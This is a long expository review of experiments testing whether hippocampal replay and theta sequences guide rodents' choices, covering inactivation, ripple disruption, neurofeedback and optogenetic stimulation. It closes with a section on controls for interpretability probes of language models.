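In 2017 the neuroscientists Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody adapted a human test of planning, the two-step task, for rats. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes how it works. The rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports, A or B. Port A opens the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, and port B does the reverse. The rat then goes to the open outcome port, where it may get water. One side gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%. These reward probabilities reverse at unpredictable times, so the rat has to keep track of which side is currently better.

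Trials with an uncommon transition are the most informative. Suppose the rat chooses port A, the right outcome port opens instead of the left, and the rat gets water there. A rat with a model-free strategy repeats rewarded actions, so it will choose A again. A rat with a model-based strategy will use its knowledge that B usually leads to the right port and switch to B.

Miller, Botvinick and Brody measured the model-based strategy with a planning index. A simplified version, which looks back only one trial, is

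Index = [S(common, reward) − S(uncommon, reward)] + [S(uncommon, no reward) − S(common, no reward)]

where S is the probability that the rat repeats its previous choice after a trial of that kind. With invented numbers, the two strategies would score as follows:

| Strategy | S(common, reward) | S(uncommon, reward) | S(common, no reward) | S(uncommon, no reward) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
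| Model-based | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Model-free | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The published index uses regression weights instead of these probabilities and adds them up over several earlier trials.

The experimenters then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the dorsal hippocampus, the part most place-cell recordings come from. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, a review of tests that work in both animals and people, the injections reduced the rats' use of model-based choice. So did silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in judging value.

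The rats already knew the task, so the drug can't have stopped them from learning how it worked. But they still had to learn from each reward which outcome port was currently better, and muscimol acted on that learning as well as on their choices. A model-based rat could value each choice port c by

Q(c) = Σₒ P(o | c) · R(o)

where P(o | c) is the probability that choosing c opens outcome port o, and R(o) is the rat's estimate of how often o gives water. If R is 0.8 for the left port and 0.2 for the right, port A is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and port B is worth 0.32. Silencing the hippocampus might prevent the rat from updating R, from recalling P or from combining the two. Any of these failures would lower the planning index.

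The later experiments found that value representations in the orbitofrontal cortex drive learning rather than choice. Silencing a region can therefore reduce planning by stopping the rat from learning what its plans should aim for. The muscimol result does not show whether the hippocampus contributes in the same way.

### People with damage to the hippocampus

Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, raised another doubt about the rat experiment. Rats need so much training on the two-step task that they may develop a fixed rule that looks like planning, such as "switch after a reward on an uncommon transition". If so, they might need the hippocampus to connect events separated in time rather than to plan. People can learn the task from instructions and a little practice, so this explanation is less likely for them.

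Vikbladh and colleagues tested 19 people with epilepsy whose surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe, including on average more than half of the hippocampus on that side. In the human version of the task, participants choose a spaceship that usually flies to one of two planets, and then choose an alien that may give a reward. Over 200 trials, 19 healthy participants of similar age and IQ used a fairly even mixture of the two strategies, while the patients relied more on the model-free one. Both groups earned about the same number of rewards, because the payoffs depend mostly on luck. The evidence for this difference in strategy is not very strong, since a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

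Patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned less, even after Vikbladh and colleagues corrected for the total amount of tissue removed. The left hippocampus showed no such relationship. These comparisons involved only ten and nine people, respectively, and surgery that removes more of the hippocampus also tends to remove more of the surrounding tissue. Vikbladh and colleagues acknowledge that damage to that tissue, or the years of epilepsy before surgery, could have contributed.

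Participants also took a spatial memory test in a virtual arena. Healthy participants who were better at remembering places relative to the arena's boundary also made more model-based choices. This relationship was weaker in the patients, which fits the idea that the hippocampus contributes the same thing to both tasks. But that contribution could be a memory of how places or events are connected. A patient who poorly remembered which spaceship flies where would look less model-based, even if they compared options normally.

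Research on amnesia also suggests a role for memory. Pishdadian, Coutrot and colleagues (2024), in *Combining patient-lesion and big data approaches to reveal hippocampal contributions*, studied people with hippocampal amnesia who played Sea Hero Quest, a navigation video game. These players could still find their way when the game required them to remember little new information. This challenges the view that people always need the hippocampus to navigate by the layout of their surroundings.

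The two-step task can also miss planning impairments. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rather than the hippocampus. Neither the patients nor healthy participants showed any model-based planning on the two-step task, but the patients searched less deeply than others in a more complex board game.

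### Tasks that rats can do without a hippocampus

Outcome devaluation, another standard test of planning, is the feeding test described earlier for the alternating rat, but with a lever instead of a maze arm. Vikbladh and colleagues note that hippocampal lesions have negligible effects on performance in this test, although temporary inactivation has disrupted performance in some experiments.

The hippocampus matters more when the right action depends on where the rat is. In *Contribution of dorsal versus ventral hippocampus to the hierarchical modulation*, rats learned that the same actions produced different foods in different surroundings. When the experimenters inhibited the dorsal hippocampus, the rats could still learn these relationships but had trouble retrieving them later. Inhibiting the ventral hippocampus, at the other end of the structure, impaired both learning and retrieval.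 The dorsal result is good evidence against a role for the dorsal hippocampus in learning these relationships, but it does not show whether the rats had trouble recalling what an action would produce or using that information to choose.

*Differential functions of the dorsal and intermediate regions of the hippocampus* tested whether silencing the hippocampus also makes rats generally confused or less interested in food. The rats ran through a virtual arena for honey water. Silencing made them worse at finding their way by distant scenery, but they could still run to the goal when the experimenters removed the scenery and marked the goal with a flickering object. The drug used to silence the hippocampus had therefore not affected their ability to move toward a goal or their interest in the reward.

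The most direct challenge to a role for replay in the present decision comes from the Home-well arena, where Pfeiffer and Foster had found that replay resembled the path a rat was about to take. In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, Duszkiewicz, Rossato and colleagues (2023) silenced the dorsal and intermediate hippocampus with muscimol while rats performed the same task. The dose demonstrably inhibited hippocampal firing but had minimal effects on the rats' performance.

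If replay guided the trips Home, the rats should have had trouble finding new routes without it. They might have remembered the goal using other brain regions and worked out the direction from what they could see. Replay may therefore represent the upcoming path in this task without being necessary for taking it. *Hippocampal reactivation of planned trajectories is required for effective goal choice* reaches the opposite conclusion for a different task, in which animals choose a goal from memory. The two conclusions are compatible if rats can head for a goal without the hippocampus but need it to recall which goal to choose.

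### Cutting ripples short

Muscimol silences all hippocampal activity for hours, so it can't show which kind of activity matters. Closed-loop disruption is far more selective. An electrode in the hippocampus records the voltage, and a computer filters it for the very fast oscillation of a sharp-wave ripple. When the oscillation is strong enough, the computer triggers an electrical pulse to the ventral hippocampal commissure, a bundle of fibers that connects the left and right hippocampus, which briefly interrupts the activity. A ripple lasts only 30 to 100 milliseconds, so the system must react within a few milliseconds, and it always misses the beginning of each ripple.

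The pulse might affect behavior for reasons unrelated to the ripple, so experimenters also deliver delayed pulses. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida, 2024), the delayed pulse came 150 to 250 milliseconds after the computer detected a ripple, when that ripple would normally be over. The rat receives similar stimulation in similar places but keeps its ripples. If it performs worse only with immediate pulses, the loss of the ripples is the likely reason.

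In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav, Loren Frank and colleagues used closed-loop disruption on rats learning a W-shaped maze. From the center arm, a rat had to visit the outer arm it had not visited last time, and from either outer arm it had to return to the center. *Interplay between Hippocampal Sharp-Wave-Ripple Events and Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* (Papale, Zielinski and colleagues, 2016) reports that disrupting ripples increased errors on the outbound trips but not on the inbound ones. This is evidence against a general loss of motivation or of the sense of place, since either should have affected both directions. In a later experiment, other researchers prolonged ripples instead of interrupting them, and the rats learned an alternation task faster.

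Deceuninck and colleagues question the conclusion, drawn by many researchers, that rats need ripples to remember the last arm they visited. They point out that the rats learned the same pattern of visits over several days, so ripples might have helped them learn the rule or strengthen long-term memories. The team designed three tasks in which the rats had to remember new places each time, and disrupted ripples only after the rats had mastered the general rules.

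In one task, five rats visited four randomly chosen arms of an eight-arm maze and then had to find food in the other four. Each trial used a new set of arms, so the rats couldn't rely on memories from previous days. They completed 68% of trials without an error when the experimenters disrupted ripples, 73% with delayed pulses and 72% with no pulses. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. When the rats made mistakes, they tended to return to the arms they had visited longest ago, and disruption did not change this.

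In another task, four arms contained food throughout a day's session, and the rats had 25 trials to learn which ones. They learned the locations at a similar rate with or without ripple disruption, and by the last ten trials they needed about 4.4 visits to collect all four rewards in either case. Deceuninck and colleagues conclude that ripples during waking probably affect memory over periods longer than an hour, and are not necessary for choosing the next arm or for remembering places for a few minutes.

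This is a serious problem for the view that rats need ripples to remember the last arm. Disruption had no detectable effect on remembering four arms, which should be at least as demanding as remembering one. The experiment is less conclusive about small effects, because the margins of error in the task with 68% and 73% success were about ten percentage points in either direction. Some replay may also have survived, because replay can occur without ripples, as the title *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* suggests.

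### Disrupting ripples makes rats hesitate

Disruption may have effects that don't show up as errors. Rats sometimes hesitate at a junction and move their heads from side to side, a behavior that researchers call vicarious trial and error and associate with deliberation. Papale and colleagues studied it first in rats choosing between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The rats hesitated on 33% of laps while they were adjusting the delay to their liking, but on only 14% once they had settled into a routine. Ripples at the feeding sites were slightly less frequent before and after laps on which the rats hesitated.

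The researchers then reanalyzed the recordings from the W-shaped maze and found that rats with disrupted ripples hesitated much more at the choice point than control rats. The disrupted rats' additional errors did not fully explain this difference, which continued after initial learning.

Disrupting ripples increased hesitation, which would not be expected if ripples simply carried out the deliberation that hesitation reflects. Rats might instead use ripples at the feeding site to choose their next destination, and without them have to choose at the junction. Papale and colleagues favor the broader explanation that ripples help rats build and maintain their map of the task, so disrupting ripples leaves them less certain. We can't tell from the W-maze data which explanation is right, because the disruption continued throughout learning and may have left the rats with a worse grasp of the rule.

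The eight-arm experiments are stronger evidence for an effect on learning than for an effect on choosing the next arm. Rats that already knew the rules did not slow down on the central platform or take longer over each visit when their ripples were disrupted. If they normally used ripples to choose their next arm, they should have become more hesitant on the platform too.

Silencing hippocampal activity with muscimol also affects hesitation. In *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats*, Meyer-Mueller, Jacob and colleagues found this effect only when they injected the drug into the dorsal hippocampus. Muscimol stops both ripples, which occur mostly at the feeding sites, and theta sequences, which occur at the choice point, so experimenters have to disturb theta sequences separately to learn what they contribute.

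### Disturbing the order of place cells

Liu, Todorova and colleagues (2023), in *Associative and predictive hippocampal codes support memory-guided behaviors*, disrupted the order in which place cells fired while rats ran along particular routes. They did this by stimulating inhibitory cells in the medial entorhinal cortex with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. Place cells that had been active together still reactivated together later, but they no longer replayed those routes in order. The rats could still learn to associate a setting with reward, but they were worse at learning new, efficient routes.

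This experiment's intervention removed both theta sequences and replay, so it is hard to tell which of them the rats needed. In *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, Joshi separated the two by stimulating a different region, the medial septum, which helps generate the theta rhythm. A computer tracked the rhythm in the hippocampus and triggered pulses of light as the theta wave rose, but only while the rat was running.

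The pulses weakened theta and disturbed the regular forward sweeps of decoded position. The place cells kept their preferred locations, and the rats' replay during pauses was about as frequent, as long and as orderly as in control rats. The two experiments compare as follows:

| | Liu and colleagues | Joshi |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulated region | Medial entorhinal cortex | Medial septum |
| Order of firing while running | Disturbed | Disturbed |
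| Replay afterwards | Lost for the disturbed routes | No change found |
| Impaired behavior | Learning new, efficient routes | Learning outbound trips in a W-shaped maze |
| Spared behavior | Associating a setting with reward | No significant effect on inbound trips |

Joshi began the stimulation when the rats first entered the W-shaped maze. On outbound trips, control rats learned to avoid the arm they had just visited, but the four stimulated rats kept choosing as if at random. The stimulated rats also ran more slowly and spent longer near the choice point on these trips. On inbound trips they did not differ significantly from controls, though a comparison with only four stimulated animals could easily miss a modest effect.

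Near the choice point, positions decoded from the hippocampus of stimulated rats still reached as far ahead as in controls, but no longer at regular intervals. An analysis that ignored timing could have missed this disruption. The stimulated rats did not learn to choose correctly between the arms, which suggests that the timing of these representations matters for learning. However, the stimulation may also have affected the rats in other ways.

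In its initial assessment, the journal called the experiment important and technically rigorous but its evidence incomplete. One of the reviewers' concerns was that the rats might have had trouble remembering the last arm they visited rather than learning the rule. Either problem would be expected to produce random outbound choices. Joshi agreed that researchers have traditionally described deficits in such tasks as failures of working memory, the short-term memory an animal uses to guide its next action, but thought the term could be confusing here.

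Another concern involved the middle third of each session, when the light was off. The rats' theta sequences and choices remained impaired then, which Joshi took as a sign that early disruption might have lasting effects on learning. Further analysis after the reviews showed that theta itself had not fully recovered, and a reviewer argued that the impairment might simply be a lingering effect of the stimulation. The "off" period therefore could not reliably show how the rats behaved with normal activity restored.

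The medial septum also sends signals to the entorhinal cortex and other regions involved in navigation, so the change in behavior may not have originated in the hippocampus. Reviewers asked whether the findings on replay differed partly because replay was measured in different ways. In response, Joshi added analyses of ripples and replay during rest in a separate box and again found no clear difference between stimulated and control rats.

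Neither experiment tests whether rats use theta sequences to make a decision once they know the task. Joshi cites earlier experiments that come closer, in which cooling the medial septum, driving theta at an abnormal frequency or scrambling the rhythm impaired rats and mice on tasks they had already learned. Failure to learn the rule therefore can't explain the impairment. However, the animals may have failed to remember the previous trial, and the interventions affected more than the content of the sweeps.

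Disrupting activity outside the hippocampus can also change theta sequences. In 2019 Schmidt, Duin and Redish disrupted the medial prefrontal cortex in rats that were deciding whether to wait for food at a series of feeding sites. The rats hesitated less and had fewer, less orderly theta sequences. The early part of each sequence, which represents the rat's current position, changed more than the part that represents places ahead. This suggests the prefrontal cortex helps start the sequences. But disrupting the prefrontal cortex could have changed the rats' behavior even if the hippocampal sequences had no effect on their decisions.

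### Side effects and compensation

An intervention can change a behavior that the affected region does not normally control. Brain regions depend on steady signals from one another, so suddenly silencing one can disturb others. Otchy and colleagues showed this in 2015. When they temporarily silenced the motor cortex of rats that had learned a precisely timed sequence of lever presses, the rats performed badly. Rats with permanent damage to the same region could still perform the sequence after recovering from surgery. Temporarily silencing a region in songbirds also disrupted their song, but birds with permanent damage to that region recovered their song within days, without needing to practice.

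Otchy and colleagues concluded that the regions controlling these skills can function without the missing signals, but need time to adjust to their loss. The same could be true of a rat that chooses badly an hour after muscimol is injected into its hippocampus. Silencing the hippocampus might disturb a decision process elsewhere in the brain, even if that process doesn't use any future paths the hippocampus represents.

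Studies of permanent damage can instead understate a region's role, because other regions may take over its job. Wang (2015) compared permanent damage with temporary inactivation in rats learning to avoid a shock by moving between two compartments. Permanent damage to either end of the hippocampus had no effect on learning, and complete removal even tended to improve it, but temporary inactivation impaired it. Wang suggests that changes elsewhere in the brain, such as increased dopamine signaling, might hide the role of the hippocampus after permanent damage.

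The timing complicates this explanation. Drugs injected into the ventral hippocampus impaired learning immediately, but after injections into the dorsal hippocampus, the rats learned normally for 40 to 50 minutes before they got worse. The drugs may have had to spread to another region first. If so, an experimenter who tested the rats only after an hour would have wrongly attributed the impairment to disruption of the dorsal hippocampus.

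Brief disruption on randomly chosen trials leaves the brain less time to reorganize, but a rat may already have another way to solve the task. In the eight-arm maze, Deceuninck and colleagues observed that rats completed 73% of trials without error normally and 68% when their ripples were disrupted. Suppose that ripples guided every normal choice and that the rats switched to another, slightly less accurate strategy when they lost them. With about 150 trials in each condition, chance alone would often produce a difference of five percentage points, so the difference would not be statistically significant even though the rats normally relied on ripples.

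If a rat's fallback strategy worked as well as its usual one, disrupting the hippocampus would not reveal which one the rat normally used, no matter how many trials were run. Wolff and Ölveczky warned in a 2018 review that such experiments are especially hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. Experimenters could avoid part of this problem by changing which place the hippocampus represents, because a rat relying on another strategy would have no reason to go to the place they had chosen.

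## Can experimenters control which place the hippocampus represents?

Suppose a rat knows there is food in arm A and goes there on 90% of trials, but chooses arms at random when an experimenter silences its hippocampus. The rat may have been following a path to A that its hippocampus represented, or it may have needed its hippocampus for something else, such as recognizing the maze. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, a review, raises this problem for experiments that use stimulation to disrupt ripples. The stimulation might impair learning because it prevents replay, or because it disturbs the hippocampus when many of its cells are active.

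To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the represented path from A to B while the rat is deciding, and see whether it goes to B. With invented figures, the two explanations predict the following:

| Intervention | Rat chooses B, if the represented path guides it | Rat chooses B, if it only needs undisturbed activity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Silence the hippocampus | 50% | 50% |
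| Impose a path to A | 10% | 50% |
| Impose a path to B | 80% | 50% |

Silencing gives the same result in both columns. The useful quantity is the difference between the last two rows:

Effect of content = P(chooses B | B imposed) − P(chooses B | A imposed)

This difference is 70 percentage points if the path guides the rat and zero if it doesn't. Any side effect that the two kinds of stimulation share, such as distraction, cancels out.

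Experimenters achieved partial control in *Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit* (Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues, 2020) by disrupting replay of one kind of content and sparing another. According to IST Austria's *The librarian of memory* (2020), rats learned where food was hidden on two boards. While the rats slept, a computer decoded which board their replay represented and used light to interrupt replay of only one board. The rats later had trouble finding food on that board but not on the other, which a general disturbance would not explain. But the researchers intervened during sleep, not during a choice, and they made one memory harder to recall without directing the rats anywhere else.

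Other experimenters have tried to produce a chosen representation. Some reward an animal for producing it, which can show that the animal is able to. Others impose it by stimulating cells, which can show that the representation is sufficient to change behavior. Neither result shows that the representations an animal produces on its own guide its choices.

### Moving through a virtual arena without running

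In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) let rats control a virtual world with their place cells. Each rat first ran on a spherical treadmill that moved it through a virtual arena. It earned a drink by reaching a tall marker, which then reappeared somewhere else. After about 40 minutes of this, the researchers trained a neural network to decode the rat's virtual position from its hippocampal activity.

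They then disconnected the treadmill. The computer moved the rat's view of the arena to the decoded position, updating it ten times a second and smoothing it over three seconds. To reach the marker, the rat had to produce activity that represented places other than its current position. Three of the four rats managed this. Their trials lasted 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 seconds when they ran, although decoding and smoothing accounted for a few seconds of the difference.

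Two simulations suggest that the rats did not succeed just by changing their overall level of neural activity or by wandering around the map until they happened to hit the marker. To test the first possibility, the researchers swapped spikes among cells and ran the scrambled data through the decoder. To test the second, they kept the real paths but moved the goals. In both cases, the simulated trials took much longer than the real ones. The rats also did not need to run, as they stayed still on 10 of 161 trials and reached the marker efficiently on those too.

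In a second task, the rat stayed at the center of the arena and the decoded position moved a virtual object. The rat earned rewards while the object touched the marker. Rats could hold the object near the marker for many seconds while barely moving the treadmill. They usually turned toward the marker, but turning alone would not have been enough. Place cells represent locations in the arena, so the required activity depended on the marker's location, not just its direction from the rat.

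These results are good evidence that rats can control which place the hippocampus represents. They cannot show that the hippocampus normally directs movement, because the computer supplied the connection between the decoded place and the movement. It is also unclear whether rats can control replay. The rats changed the represented place over seconds, whereas replay lasts about a tenth of a second, and removing the bursts of activity in which replay usually occurs did not worsen performance in the object task. Lai and colleagues point out that similar fast sequences occur during sleep, so producing them does not seem to require intention.

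Using the interface may also change the map it reads. *Causal control of spatial navigation by a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Micou, 2024) describes a similar system on a one-dimensional virtual track. Its decoder was accurate on ordinary trials but performed poorly when it controlled the animal's movement, until it was retrained on attempts to use the interface. Using the interface also altered the animal's ordinary representation of the track, whereas being moved by an autopilot did not. In the arena, by contrast, activity during virtual navigation matched the original place map about as well as activity during running did. This difference matters because if a rat learns a new code to operate a device, its activity is weaker evidence of how it normally represents distant places.

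### Representing an arm that the rat cannot see

In the virtual arena, the rats could always see the marker, and they could watch the results of their activity and correct them. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, removed both aids. Their six rats had to represent the far end of one arm of a Y-shaped maze while staying near a central port, where they could not see that end.

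At the start of each session, the rats visited both arms while the researchers recorded their place cells. The researchers chose one arm as the target and switched it every three days. In the next phase, a computer decoded the represented position every 6 milliseconds. It played a tone if, averaged over 30 milliseconds, more than 40% of the decoded probability fell on the last 25 centimetres of the target arm, and less than 20% fell on each of the opposite arm and the central area. The rat then had three seconds to poke its nose into the central port for milk.

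The same rats had earlier earned milk by turning their heads toward an arm. When they instead earned milk for representing the end of the chosen arm, those representations were about twice as common as in the head-turning task, and the increase was significant in five of the six rats. Representations of the base of that arm, which was closer and partly visible, did not increase. Looking toward the arm does not explain the result, because the decoded position stayed in the central area when the rats earned milk for turning their heads.

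It is less clear how precisely the rats could select one arm. Representations of the opposite arm's end were not significantly more common than in the head-turning sessions, but they increased over training. Coulter and colleagues suggest that the increase occurred because each arm was the target in turn. The head-turning sessions always came first, so growing familiarity with the task could also explain some of the difference, but a purely general effect is unlikely because representations of the base of the arm did not increase.

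The representations the rats learned to produce did not look much like planned routes. Between 65% and 75% of those that triggered the tone covered only the target or jumped straight to it from the rat's position, and just 1–4% ran along the length of the arm. Only 6–11% of remote representations coincided with ripples, and these did not reliably become more common with training. Most of the others occurred while the rat was still. The milk was always at the central port, so the rats never had to use what they represented to choose an arm. The experiment shows that rats can represent an unseen place, but it does not test whether doing so affects their choices.

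Rats can, however, learn to produce more ripples. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2023), in *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay in rats*, trained four rats to hold their noses in a port until electrodes detected a large ripple, which earned them food. At a second port, the same rats waited about as long for food that did not depend on a ripple. Before the reward, ripples were about twice as frequent at the first port as at the second. The ripples did not become consistently larger, and after the reward the trained rats produced fewer than untrained rats did.

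The extra ripples replayed the usual range of places, since the rats earned food for any large ripple regardless of its content. The training did not significantly affect how well the rats remembered which arm of the maze contained food. So rats can influence when ripples occur, but these experiments provide no good evidence that they can choose what the ripples represent.

### Stimulating the cells for a chosen place

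In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* by Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), experimenters activated place cells directly. Mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and got sugar water if they stopped and licked in a reward zone near the end. If they licked more than ten times elsewhere, the trial ended without a reward. The researchers used a microscope to record about 600 hippocampal neurons at once and identify the place cells for different parts of the track. They then stimulated selected cells with light for about one second as the mouse passed the middle of the track.

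When the researchers stimulated place cells for the reward zone, the mice licked more in the middle of the track, where there was no reward. On average, only about 15 of these cells responded. The mice did not lick more when they stimulated cells for the start of the track, or a larger number of cells that did not represent places. The effect therefore depended on which cells were active, not just on the amount of stimulation.

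When the stimulation targeted cells for the start of the track, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than when it targeted reward-zone cells. Robinson and colleagues suggest that on some trials the mice were keeping track of how far they had run, and that the stimulation set this estimate back.

This is direct evidence that place-cell activity can drive behavior that fits the place it represents. But both effects make most sense as errors about the mouse's current position. A mouse that licks in the middle of the track is acting as if it were already in the reward zone, whereas a mouse planning to reach the zone should keep running. The track also had only one route, so the mice had no alternatives to compare. And the researchers stimulated the cells in groups based on their location in the tissue, which did not reproduce the order in which the cells fire along a path.

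Some of the stimulated cells might have represented reward instead of place. The researchers estimate that there were only one or two such cells per session, but with about 15 responding cells in total, even a few could matter. The stimulation also altered the map, as many cells, including cells that the researchers had not targeted, later shifted their preferred locations toward the middle of the track. After stimulation of reward-zone cells, the mice licked less in the real reward zone.

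In an earlier experiment, described by Azvolinsky in *Modifying Memories During Sleep*, French researchers linked a location to a reward in sleeping mice by stimulating a reward pathway when a place cell fired. The mice later visited that cell's preferred location more often. Robinson and colleagues caution that the stimulation probably also rewarded activity in other brain regions that accompanied the cell's firing. Even without that problem, the experiment does not test what the mice represented during the choice, because they learned about the place before they chose.

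### Changing which setting a mouse remembers

Experimenters have come closer to the missing test by changing the setting that the hippocampus represents. In *Dentate gyrus ensembles gate context-dependent neural states and memory retrieval*, researchers marked cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, that were active while mice explored a particular setting. They later put the mice in an unfamiliar setting with two scented wells. Untreated mice dug equally in both. When a drug activated the marked cells, the mice spent more time digging in the well whose scent they had learned to associate with the original setting.

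Drugs act slowly, so this experiment cannot show when the activity mattered. Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, used light to intervene during individual decisions. Mice ran up the stem of a virtual T-shaped maze and saw a guide on the left or right. They had to turn toward the guide in one setting and away from it in the other. Cues that identified the setting appeared only in the first half of the stem, so the mice had to remember the setting during the second half.

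The researchers made the dentate gyrus cells that were active in one setting (the "marked" setting) sensitive to light, then used light to reactivate them on 30% of later trials. When they reactivated the cells during the second half of the stem in the other setting, the mice tended to wrongly apply the marked setting's rule. The mice did so on both left and right turns, so the light was not simply biasing them toward one side. The light had no significant effect in the marked setting, where the mice were presumably already representing the right context.

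A control group shows that the effect depends on what the reactivated cells represent. In four other mice, the researchers marked cells that were active while the animals sat in the dark and received rewards at random. Reactivating these cells made the mice choose at chance in both settings, as a general disturbance would, whereas reactivating cells for a setting produced the choices that suited that setting.

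The researchers also recorded from the prefrontal cortex in four mice. Reactivation shifted activity there toward the pattern for the marked setting, typically within about 850 milliseconds. The mice applied that setting's rule when the shift lasted, and the rule for the setting they were actually in when it faded. The hippocampal activity therefore probably affected their choices through what they remembered about their surroundings.

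The experiment by Julian and colleagues comes close to the ideal design because it changed what the hippocampus represented during a decision, and the mouse's choice changed to match. It also gives some evidence that mice ordinarily use hippocampal memory in this task, since inhibiting the dentate gyrus impaired their performance. But the hippocampus was representing the setting the mouse was in, not a path it might take. A mouse could switch rules without representing either arm or predicting what it would find there.

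### What is still missing

Experimenters have shown that rats can represent distant places on demand, and that hippocampal activity can be enough to drive behavior linked to a place or setting. But they have not shown that animals ordinarily choose by following the future paths their hippocampus represents. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have replaced a replayed path or theta sweep toward one place with one toward another during a choice, then tested whether the animal went to the second place. *Awake replay (2025)*, a review of rodent research, finds only marginal evidence that replay supports decisions as the animal makes them, and stronger reasons to think it helps with learning and memory.

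Speed is one obstacle. *RealtimeDecoder* describes software that decodes hippocampal activity and reacts within tens of milliseconds. In the Y-maze experiment, the computer averaged activity over 30 milliseconds and took about another 30 to decode it. A 100-millisecond replay event would be more than half over by then. The forward part of a theta sweep lasts only about 60 milliseconds, so an experimenter might have to predict the next sweep. The stimulation on the virtual track lasted one second, or about eight theta cycles.

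It is also hard to make the hippocampus represent a chosen place. In *CA3 transiently modulates spatial representation in CA1 (2026)*, researchers stimulated CA3, which sends signals to CA1. Existing CA1 place cells shifted their preferred locations and the map temporarily deteriorated, but the location where stimulation occurred did not become overrepresented. An experimenter who wanted the hippocampus to represent arm B would therefore have to check that stimulation had produced that representation and not just a less accurate map.

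Even if an imposed path sent the rat to B, the signal might have been strong enough to override whatever the rat normally relies on. The result would show how the rat normally chooses only if the stimulation resembled natural activity in strength and timing, and the rat's own representations affected its choices in a similar way on trials without stimulation.

Failing to send the rat to B could also mislead experimenters. A rat that represents paths to compare them might consider B, predict that it will find no food there, and still choose A. Experimenters could reduce this problem by making both arms equally attractive, so the rat would have no reason to reject B.

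## How do probe controls show what a network holds?

Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every activation in a network and rerun it as often as they like. This makes it easy to train probes and to check whether a probe's success reflects anything the network computed.

Suppose a language model continues 1,000 stories from their opening sentences, and a probe predicts from the activations at the end of each opening which animal will appear. The probe is right 60% of the time. The model may have settled on the animal in advance, but the probe could also reach 60% in other ways:

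- Frequencies: if 60% of the stories feature a fox, a probe that always answers "fox" is right 60% of the time.
- Memorization: if the same names or phrases recur across the stories, a large probe can memorize which animal went with each of them.
- Working it out from the input: if openings set in a forest usually lead to foxes, the probe can detect the forest and draw the conclusion itself.

Each control for probes targets one or more of these shortcuts.

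### Predictors that never see the network

The simplest control is a baseline that predicts answers only from how common each one is. Ma and Rui used one when they probed ordinary text for future tokens. Their probes were less accurate for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than the token-frequency baseline. Without this comparison, the remaining accuracy could have been mistaken for weak foresight.

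A stricter control is a probe trained on the raw input, such as the one Bush and colleagues trained on the Sokoban board. If it does as well as a probe trained on the activations, the activations are no evidence that the network has worked anything out.

If the activations do better, the interpretation needs some care. A network computes its activations A from its input T, so they cannot contain more information about the future F than the input does:

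I(F; A) ≤ I(F; T)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A raw-input baseline can therefore show only that the network has put information into a form that a simple probe can read, not that the network holds information absent from the input. Outperforming a strong baseline is better evidence of this than outperforming a crude one, which is easy to do.

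### Untrained networks

A network with random weights still mixes its input into many new combinations, and a probe may succeed by using some of these. Researchers therefore also probe an untrained network with the same architecture.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained linear probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate. When they replaced the trained layers with untrained ones and kept only ELMo's representations of individual words, a probe still reached 96.3%. Most of the accuracy evidently did not depend on what those layers had learned. A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, and untrained layers pass that identity on.

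The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing probes with ones trained on random representations. It cites a finding that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialized network appear to follow any procedure a researcher has in mind.

### Control tasks with random labels

An untrained network does not reveal how much a probe has memorized. For that, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang then defined

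Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, they obtained these results, in percent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe was much worse at memorizing arbitrary labels, which makes its success on the real ones more informative.

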